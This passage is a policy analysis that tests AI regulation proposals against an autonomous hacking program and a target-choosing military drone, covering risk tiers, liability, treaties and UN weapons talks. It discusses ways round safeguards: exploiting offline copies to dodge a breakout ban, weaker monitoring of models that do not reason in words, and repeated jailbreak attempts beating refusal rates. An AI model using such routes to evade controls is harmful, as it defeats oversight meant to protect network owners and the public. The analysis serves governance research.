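The test case is a program that only finds and exploits software flaws, and does so at the level of a human expert. Its user names a target, and the program works unsupervised until it breaks in or fails. Its developer trained it from scratch, on code alone, with 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Such a program may not exist yet, since the well-documented systems this capable all use general models.

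Aguirre's risk tiers require a safety case and audits for the hacking program, but his liability rule can exempt it from strict liability because it is narrow. His example of a narrow autonomous system, the self-driving car, helps explain the inconsistency. He exempts the car from strict liability on the understanding that it remains under "the significant regulation it already is". Cars already have safety regulators, but nobody has to approve a hacking program before its developer sells it. Aguirre also writes in Keep the Future Human that systems with two of the three dangerous properties "will require major efforts to manage". Only the risk tiers reflect that view. He could fix this by granting the narrow exemption only where another regulator already examines the product.

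If the program used a general language model, as the systems in DARPA's contest did, its developer would have a weaker claim to the exemption. Aguirre requires a narrow system to have been trained specifically for its tasks, and the general model was not trained specifically to find flaws.

The draft treaty would not cover the test case, because training it took half the computation at which monitoring begins. The test case also doesn't meet the American bill's definitions of superintelligence. The agency that Sanders and Casar propose could supervise the removal of the program's hacking ability, but might never notice such a small program.

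The British bill is the strictest. The program has one of the bill's precursor skills, so anyone who deliberately improved it could face life imprisonment. A defence lawyer might still argue that progress in such a narrow program does not show that superintelligence is approaching. Under Drexler's AI services, the program is a service with a definite end, and no rule applies to it.

### An attack that the operator ordered

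The test case is too small to need a training licence from ControlAI's regulator, but the ban on breakout applies to models of any size.

A program that attacks the network its user named has arguably not escaped its environment, since it went where it was sent. But the regulator can also forbid access to external systems "even with authorisation", so an operator's order is no defence, and the ban can cover an ordinary criminal attack as well as an AI's own escape. This applies only to kinds of access the regulator has already judged unsafe. Case-by-case judgments would usually come too late, so the regulator would need a general rule in advance.

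ControlAI doesn't say whose authorisation it means. A criminal who orders an attack has authorised it as the operator, but the owner of the target has not. When a company hires a security firm to test its defences, both the operator and the owner have agreed. The wording would let the regulator forbid both the criminal attack and the test. The most sensible rule would probably forbid unsupervised break-ins without the owner's consent and allow tests that stay within agreed limits.

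Users could also get around the breakout ban. In DARPA's contest, each system worked in an isolated network, on copies of the software. A hacking program could do the same with a copy of software that a bank uses, then give its user a finished exploit to deliver with a few lines of ordinary code. The ban would not apply, because the AI would have accessed nothing outside its own environment. ControlAI's rule on unbounded systems might apply under its stricter reading.

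### What a guardrail could check

A Scientist AI guardrail would have more information to judge by here than in biology. Before a legitimate test, the owner of a network normally agrees to a list of machines the testers may attack, and the guardrail could check every proposed action against that list. Much of this checking needs no AI, because ordinary software can tell whether a machine's address is on the list.

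Consent and consequences are harder to judge. A criminal might forge the owner's agreement. An attack on a permitted machine might shut down a hospital that depends on it. If the program finds a flaw in widely used software, its report could help thousands of owners protect themselves or help a criminal attack them, depending on who reads it first. The guardrail would have to estimate these risks from the information its operator provided.

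In OpenAI's safeguards for Astra, for example, automatic monitors check the model's written reasoning as well as its actions, and can stop it partway through a task. The test case, a program trained only on code, might not explain itself in words, which would leave the monitors with less to check. In this respect a general model is easier to supervise.

OpenAI also reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in a test of tricks for getting forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If every attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed nearly 60 per cent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI has other checks behind the refusals, but the risk from repeated attempts is another reason to design guardrails that take a customer's earlier requests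 into account.

### Could a tuned general model claim to be narrow?

Suppose a company takes a general model of about GPT-4's size, tunes it for hacking and sells it as a security tool that works without supervision. The company might call the product narrow, since the final training, the instructions and the interface all concern security.

That claim should usually fail under Aguirre's definition, which requires a fixed and quite limited scope. The tuned model can probably still plan a holiday or explain chemistry. The packaging limits what customers can easily ask for but doesn't change the model's abilities, and a customer who has the weights can discard the packaging. An auditor would do best to test the model on tasks outside security and ignore the product's description.

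A small language model tuned until it does nothing except label code as flawed or sound is narrow in any useful sense, at least until someone retrains it. But developers often want to keep the model's other abilities. *Llama-based source code vulnerability detection* defends using a fairly large general model partly on the grounds that it could later also reason about flaws and write security reports.

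Losing the narrow exemption might make very little difference to the company. A model of GPT-4's size needs about a fifth of the computation that Aguirre's exemption for small models could allow, so the company could avoid strict liability without writing a safety case. Yet the tuned model is general, autonomous and expert at hacking. If it also matches experts across a broad range of other tasks, it belongs in RT-3, where the authorities must approve a safety plan before training. The gap in strictness between the liability and licensing rules would then be wider than it is for the narrow program.

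When a model is distilled from a larger one, Aguirre's count of computation includes the larger model, but it stops wherever a human "has provided a significant change to the input". A company might have its staff revise the larger model's outputs before training the smaller one on them, and then claim that the smaller model's count starts from zero. Defining "significant" strictly could close this loophole.

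The treaty focuses more on new training than on a model's origins. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of text or code. At that rate, a developer could train an existing 8-billion-parameter model on about 200 billion more tokens, a large amount for security training, before reaching the monitoring threshold.

The table compares the two cases.

| Proposal | Program that only hacks | General model tuned for hacking |
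|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | Registration, a safety case and audits, but probably no strict liability | At least the same, or advance approval of a safety plan; may avoid strict liability by using little computation |
| *A Narrow Path* and ControlAI's briefs | No training licence; the breakout ban applies if the regulator judges the access unsafe | The same ban; also a training licence above 10^25 FLOP and an application licence if the original model is licensed |
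| Draft treaty | No oversight | No new general model above 10^24 FLOP, but no oversight of light tuning of an existing one |
| US bill (Sanders and Casar) | Probably legal, unless the agency orders its hacking ability removed | Illegal if it matches people across a broad range of tasks |
| UK bill | Deliberate improvement is probably a serious crime | The same, with a stronger case for the prosecution |
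| Comprehensive AI Services | No rule | No rule |
| Scientist AI | Optional guardrail on its actions | Optional guardrail on its actions and written reasoning |

### Does the danger depend on generality?

The best argument for rules based on generality is that the most alarming results so far come from general models. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* says the company plans as though each new model could reach "High", the level below Critical. Hacking has also improved at about the same pace as programming. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models complete 80 per cent of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Using data from METR, a research non-profit, it calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software engineering. If hacking skill comes with general ability, limits on general models will also limit hacking, whether or not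 they were designed to.

But software engineering is the skill closest to hacking. The two trends show that a model that programs better usually hacks better too, but not that hacking also requires knowledge of law, history or chemistry. A model trained only on code might have improved at hacking just as much.

Evidence from smaller models weakens the argument further. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) found that suitable tools and context sharply improved the security findings of weaker models but barely improved those of the strongest. The strongest models therefore seem to have much of the skill built in, while weaker ones can make up part of the difference with help. The paper also notes that many tests use published flaws, which a model may have seen in training, so some reported successes may reflect memory.

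On balance, dangerous hacking skill seems to appear first in general models and then spread, at least in part, to smaller and cheaper systems. Rules on general models could delay its arrival but would do much less to limit its spread, particularly where a proposal exempts small or narrow systems regardless of what they were trained on.

An institute such as AISI could test this. It could take a general model that completes the 32-step simulation, distil its hacking skill into a small model, and train another small model of the same size on code alone. All three would attack the same networks. Preferably, the networks would have active defenders and flaws discovered after the models were trained, and each model would make many more than ten attempts. The institute would also have to test the small models on unrelated tasks to check that they were narrow. It should keep their weights secret,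 since a successful experiment would produce a dangerous program.

If both small models failed even with good tools, rules based on generality would look adequate for now. If only the distilled model succeeded, regulators would need to trace each system's origins, much as Aguirre proposes, and end his exemptions for small and narrow systems. If the model trained only on code succeeded, that would be the worst result for these proposals, because a dangerous hacking system would not need general ability or have to be distilled from a general model, and only a rule about hacking itself would cover it.

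## Weapons: systems built by or for governments

A government could enforce a rule about hacking programs against the companies and criminals who build them. It would have more trouble with a rule about weapons, because it orders most of them itself. If an army buys a drone that picks its own targets, the agency that would license the drone and the prosecutor who would bring a case work for the same state as the army. (States also hack each other, and have the same reason to go easy on their own hackers.)

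Armies use AI in weapons and in command systems, which gather reports, suggest targets and help officers plan. A drone's AI is usually narrow and acts by itself, whereas a command system may run on a general language model and only give advice.

### What the authors say about armies

Aguirre comments on military AI in several places in *Keep the Future Human* without proposing a rule. If governments are going to build AI into weapons and command systems, he writes, it must be trustworthy and secure, "which current AI simply is not". Taken literally, this would have ruled out every AI weapon that existed in March 2025, but the "if" suggests he expects governments to go ahead. He offers the remark as national security advice, alongside a proposal for an Apollo-style American programme to develop secure and controllable AI.

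Elsewhere he says that automating life-and-death decisions or judicial matters is likely to violate moral or legal principles. His remedy is to apply and extend existing legal frameworks, which for a weapon presumably means the law of war. He also criticises the EU's AI Act for exempting military AI, so his own risk tiers probably apply to armies. But he doesn't explain in his appendix on the tiers how a national authority would refuse a licence to its own defence ministry.

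ControlAI comes closest to permitting government weapons systems when it says in its US brief that specialised AI can protect American soldiers, but this remark creates no exemption. Its licensing rules apply to "companies developing AI models", so a contractor would need a licence for a large model, but it is unclear whether an army laboratory would. The prohibitions apply to AI systems regardless of who builds them.

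ControlAI also advises against putting the regulator inside the Department of Defense, because legal rules, such as those on handling information about Americans, would make it hard for a defence agency to work with AI companies. This reason is unrelated to weapons, but an outside agency could also more easily say no to the Pentagon. The president, who commands the armed forces, would nominate the agency's commissioners, but Senate confirmation, staggered terms and a near-even split between the parties would give them some independence.

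In their longer plan, Miotti and colleagues aim to prevent "anyone" from developing superintelligence. The natural reading of "anyone" includes armies, but this aim does not restrict weapons that use narrow AI.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted applies its training limits to armies too. Their list of the risks of AI as a tool includes military abilities that undermine deterrence and encourage a country to strike first, but they rank these risks below losing control to a superintelligence. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would have each country explicitly promise not to conduct forbidden training runs or permit them on its territory.

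Under that draft, a country that wanted to train a medium-sized targeting model would have to give an international agency supervised access to all the training data, and that data might reveal what the country's satellites can see. For a model above the upper limit, the country would need an exception approved by two-thirds of a fifteen-member council that includes all the permanent members of the UN Security Council. An armed drone arguably falls under the suggested exception for self-driving vehicles, but ten governments are unlikely to vote for a rival's weapon. Most armies would probably keep their models small enough to avoid oversight.

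The main prohibitions in ControlAI's draft for the British parliament also apply to the Crown, meaning the state. The definitions in the summary of Sanders and Casar's American bill contain no exception for military systems. The bill's prison terms and "corporate death penalty" would be easier to apply to a contractor than to an army. Bengio and colleagues propose no limit on military use of Scientist AI.

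A defence ministry could cite an exemption for weapons in court. It would have less to rely on if a proposal didn't mention weapons, because other law, including the law of war, would still apply. The difference may be small, since the ministry can go ahead in either case unless somebody is willing and able to enforce that other law.

### A drone that chooses its targets

The test case is a small armed drone whose operator sets an area and a type of target before launch. The drone then searches the area and attacks whatever it classifies as a match, without human approval. A contractor built it for an army and trained its model on video, using 10^21 FLOP. It fits the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition in *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* (2026), which says that autonomous weapons "select and apply force to targets without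 human intervention". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say armies have already used such drones in some conflicts, though not yet widely.

Under Aguirre's definitions, the drone is strong in autonomy and weak in generality. Its intelligence depends on the task. He notes that AI already beats people at drone racing, so the drone may well fly at expert level. It may be much worse than a trained soldier at recognising that someone is trying to surrender. Since his definition refers to the tasks a model performs best, flying skill alone is probably enough to put the drone in RT-2, which requires registration, a safety case and audits.

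An official who cared more about the drone's judgement of targets could place it in RT-1, where a safety case may not be required. A drone that often mistook civilians for soldiers would then, perversely, get lighter regulation than one that rarely did.

The RT-2 rules are also a poor fit for weapons. The developer has to show that the risk of "major harm" stays below an authorised level, but a weapon that works as intended does major harm, so the authorities would have to count only harm to people it was not meant to harm. The developer also needs approval from national authorities "wherever the model can be used". This is sensible for a car sold in several countries, but the developer of a military drone would need approval from the country that the army plans to attack.

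Aguirre wants any guarantee to consist of a number and a reason to believe it. Suppose tests show that the drone attacks the wrong target 1 per cent of the time. An army that launched 2,000 drones would expect about 20 attacks on the wrong target if the battlefield resembled the test range. It usually won't, because the enemy will disguise its vehicles and hide among civilians. The Red Cross similarly contrasts unpredictable autonomous weapons with a bullet, which follows a predictable path.

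ControlAI would not require a training licence for a model this small, but two of its prohibitions might apply. A drone that strays outside its assigned area has arguably escaped its designated environment. The prohibition on unbounded systems is harder to apply, because Miotti's "capabilities of concern" are those that people consider dangerous or that a particular country outlaws. The ability to kill is dangerous, but an army's weapons are normally legal in its own country.

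The drone probably falls outside the British draft too, though a large swarm might not. That draft defines superintelligence partly by the ability to neutralise the country's armed forces or police. If the Ministry of Defence built a swarm capable of defeating a foreign army, the same swarm might be able to defeat the British army if someone turned it against them. On a literal reading, the swarm could therefore count as an illegal superintelligence, even if its drones were quite simple.

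A Scientist AI guardrail for an armed drone would have to allow the killing of an intended target and estimate the chance of killing someone else. It would also have to run on the drone, because an enemy could jam the radio link to a guardrail on a distant computer. Armies want drones that choose their own targets partly because jamming can also cut off a human pilot. When the link works well enough for a remote guardrail, a person could probably use it to approve the target.

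| Proposal | Does it apply to armies? | Effect on the drone |
|---|---|---|
| *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) | Probably | Registration, a safety case and audits if it counts as expert; otherwise perhaps a safety case. No strict liability. |
| ControlAI's US brief | Licences are for companies; prohibitions cover any AI system | No training licence; two prohibitions might apply |
| Draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Yes | No oversight, because training took too little computation |
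| US bill (Sanders and Casar) | The definitions contain no military exception | Outside both definitions |
| UK bill (ControlAI and Sobel) | Yes | Probably legal, though a large swarm might not be |
| Comprehensive AI Services (Drexler) | It sets no rules | None |
| Scientist AI (Bengio and colleagues) | It sets no limit on military use | Optional guardrail |

### Suing a state

Liability is weaker for government weapons than in any other domain because of sovereign immunity, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent. In the United States, Congress has consented to many claims through the Federal Tort Claims Act, but not to claims arising from wartime combat or injuries suffered abroad. Those exceptions rule out claims by most of the people whom an American drone might wrongly attack.

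The Act doesn't allow strict liability either. In *Laird v. Nelms* (1972), a case about damage from the sonic booms of military aircraft, the Supreme Court held that people could not sue the government merely because an activity was abnormally dangerous. Aguirre wants to apply that label to the riskiest AI, so Congress would have to change the Act before his rule could bind the armed forces, even for a highly general and autonomous military system. That change wouldn't affect the drone, which can claim the safe harbour for narrow systems.

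Victims abroad could sue in their own courts, but international law generally protects foreign states from such suits over what their armed forces do in war. The International Court of Justice upheld this protection in 2012 in a case between Germany and Italy, even though the claims concerned grave crimes from the Second World War.

A contractor is easier to sue than the government, and Aguirre's liability rules are meant for those who create and provide a system. But under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), an American contractor generally escapes liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of any dangers it knew about and the government didn't.

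This defence may be weaker for AI. An army can specify a drone's speed and range precisely, but nobody can specify in advance how a trained network will judge every object it detects. A court might decide that the specifications never included the behaviour that caused a death, and hold the contractor responsible. That risk would give contractors a strong reason to test their models carefully. They would probably also ask the government to agree to cover any damages, which would shift the cost back to the state.

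### A separate campaign

Some of the people behind these proposals address weapons in other work. Aguirre's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, published an open letter in 2015 calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control, and has campaigned on the subject since. Its founder Max Tegmark complained in November 2026, after the latest UN talks, that states had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year". Aguirre describes *Keep the Future Human* as his own opinion but compatible with the institute's position. The institute's separate campaign may explain why he says so little about weapons in the essay.

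In 2023 the institute also published a scorecard of 17 positions on AI governance, which covered whether each one exempted military AI. It gave a tick to the twelve it judged had no exemption and a cross to the other five, including both versions of the EU AI Act on the list. It gave its own proposed safety standards a tick.

A tick doesn't mean much, because the institute seems to have given one wherever it found no explicit exemption. Anthropic's policy for its own models received a tick, although a company's policy can't bind an army. So did a proposal from GovAI, a research centre, for international governance of *civilian* AI. Two of the crosses are equally uninformative, because they went to a talk and an essay that propose no rules anyone could be exempt from. It would be more useful to know whether a proposal names the armed forces and who would enforce it against them.

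### The UN talks

The main talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. On 21 November 2026, a review conference in Geneva gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. A month before the conference, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument.

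### Should the AI proposals leave weapons to arms control?

Arms-control negotiators can define a weapon by what it does. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Under that rule, the test-case drone would be illegal if its operator could set it to target people, while a version that attacked only tanks would face restrictions. None of the AI proposals makes this distinction, although it matters far more than the drone's generality or training compute. Negotiators could start from the expert group's draft elements, which the ICRC judged in August 2026 to be a "strong and sufficient basis" for treaty negotiations.

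Including autonomous weapons in a treaty on superintelligence could also prevent the treaty from being adopted. It would need the support of the United States, which has just opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons. Aguirre observes that major powers have rarely been stopped from developing a technology they strongly want. He contrasts this with cloned or genetically engineered soldiers, which armies could probably create but have chosen not to. Governments might make the same choice about superintelligence if they were convinced that nobody could control it. They plainly do want drones, so a treaty that covered both would have to overcome a much stronger military interest.

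However, leaving autonomous weapons to arms control means relying on a treaty that doesn't exist. General rules of war, such as the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants, do apply to an autonomous drone. But the UN and ICRC's *Joint call* warns that, without a specific agreement, states can hold different views about how those rules apply to autonomous weapons. An army can therefore approve its own drone under its own reading of the law.

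The consensus rule makes delay easy. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5* (2025), from the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, describes states preventing substantial debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure or by blocking observers. Reuters reported that Russian objections to the rules of procedure also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled in November 2026. In *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, a diplomat told Farge that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but that a protocol was still possible.

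Some observers and former military officials suggest negotiating outside the convention. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did so successfully, but the United States and Russia joined neither treaty.

Command systems are a harder problem for arms control than drones. Aguirre imagines a commander whose AI works at many times human speed and repeatedly gives good advice, until the commander only clicks "yes, go ahead". If a system proposes 100 targets in an hour and an officer approves each one, the officer has an average of 36 seconds per target. A rule against weapons that attack "without human intervention" would probably not apply, because a human approved every target. Aguirre's idea of meaningful control is stricter, since it requires that people don't delegate the important decisions.

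The AI proposals are more useful here, because a command system may well run on a large general model. Aguirre would require registration, a safety case and audits for such a model if it matches experts across a broad range of tasks, even if it only gives advice. ControlAI would require the company that trained the model to get a licence if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, and the treaty would forbid training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP. A military exemption would remove these checks from the systems where they could do the most good. It would also undermine a ban on superintelligence, because a company could continue the forbidden work inside a defence ministry.

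It is probably best to cover drones with a weapons treaty and to apply the rules on general AI to armies without exemption. Until there is such a treaty, legislatures can act through the defence budget, which doesn't depend on licences, lawsuits or other countries. A parliament could refuse to pay for weapons that target people without human approval, and require the army to report how long its officers spend on each target that a command system proposes.
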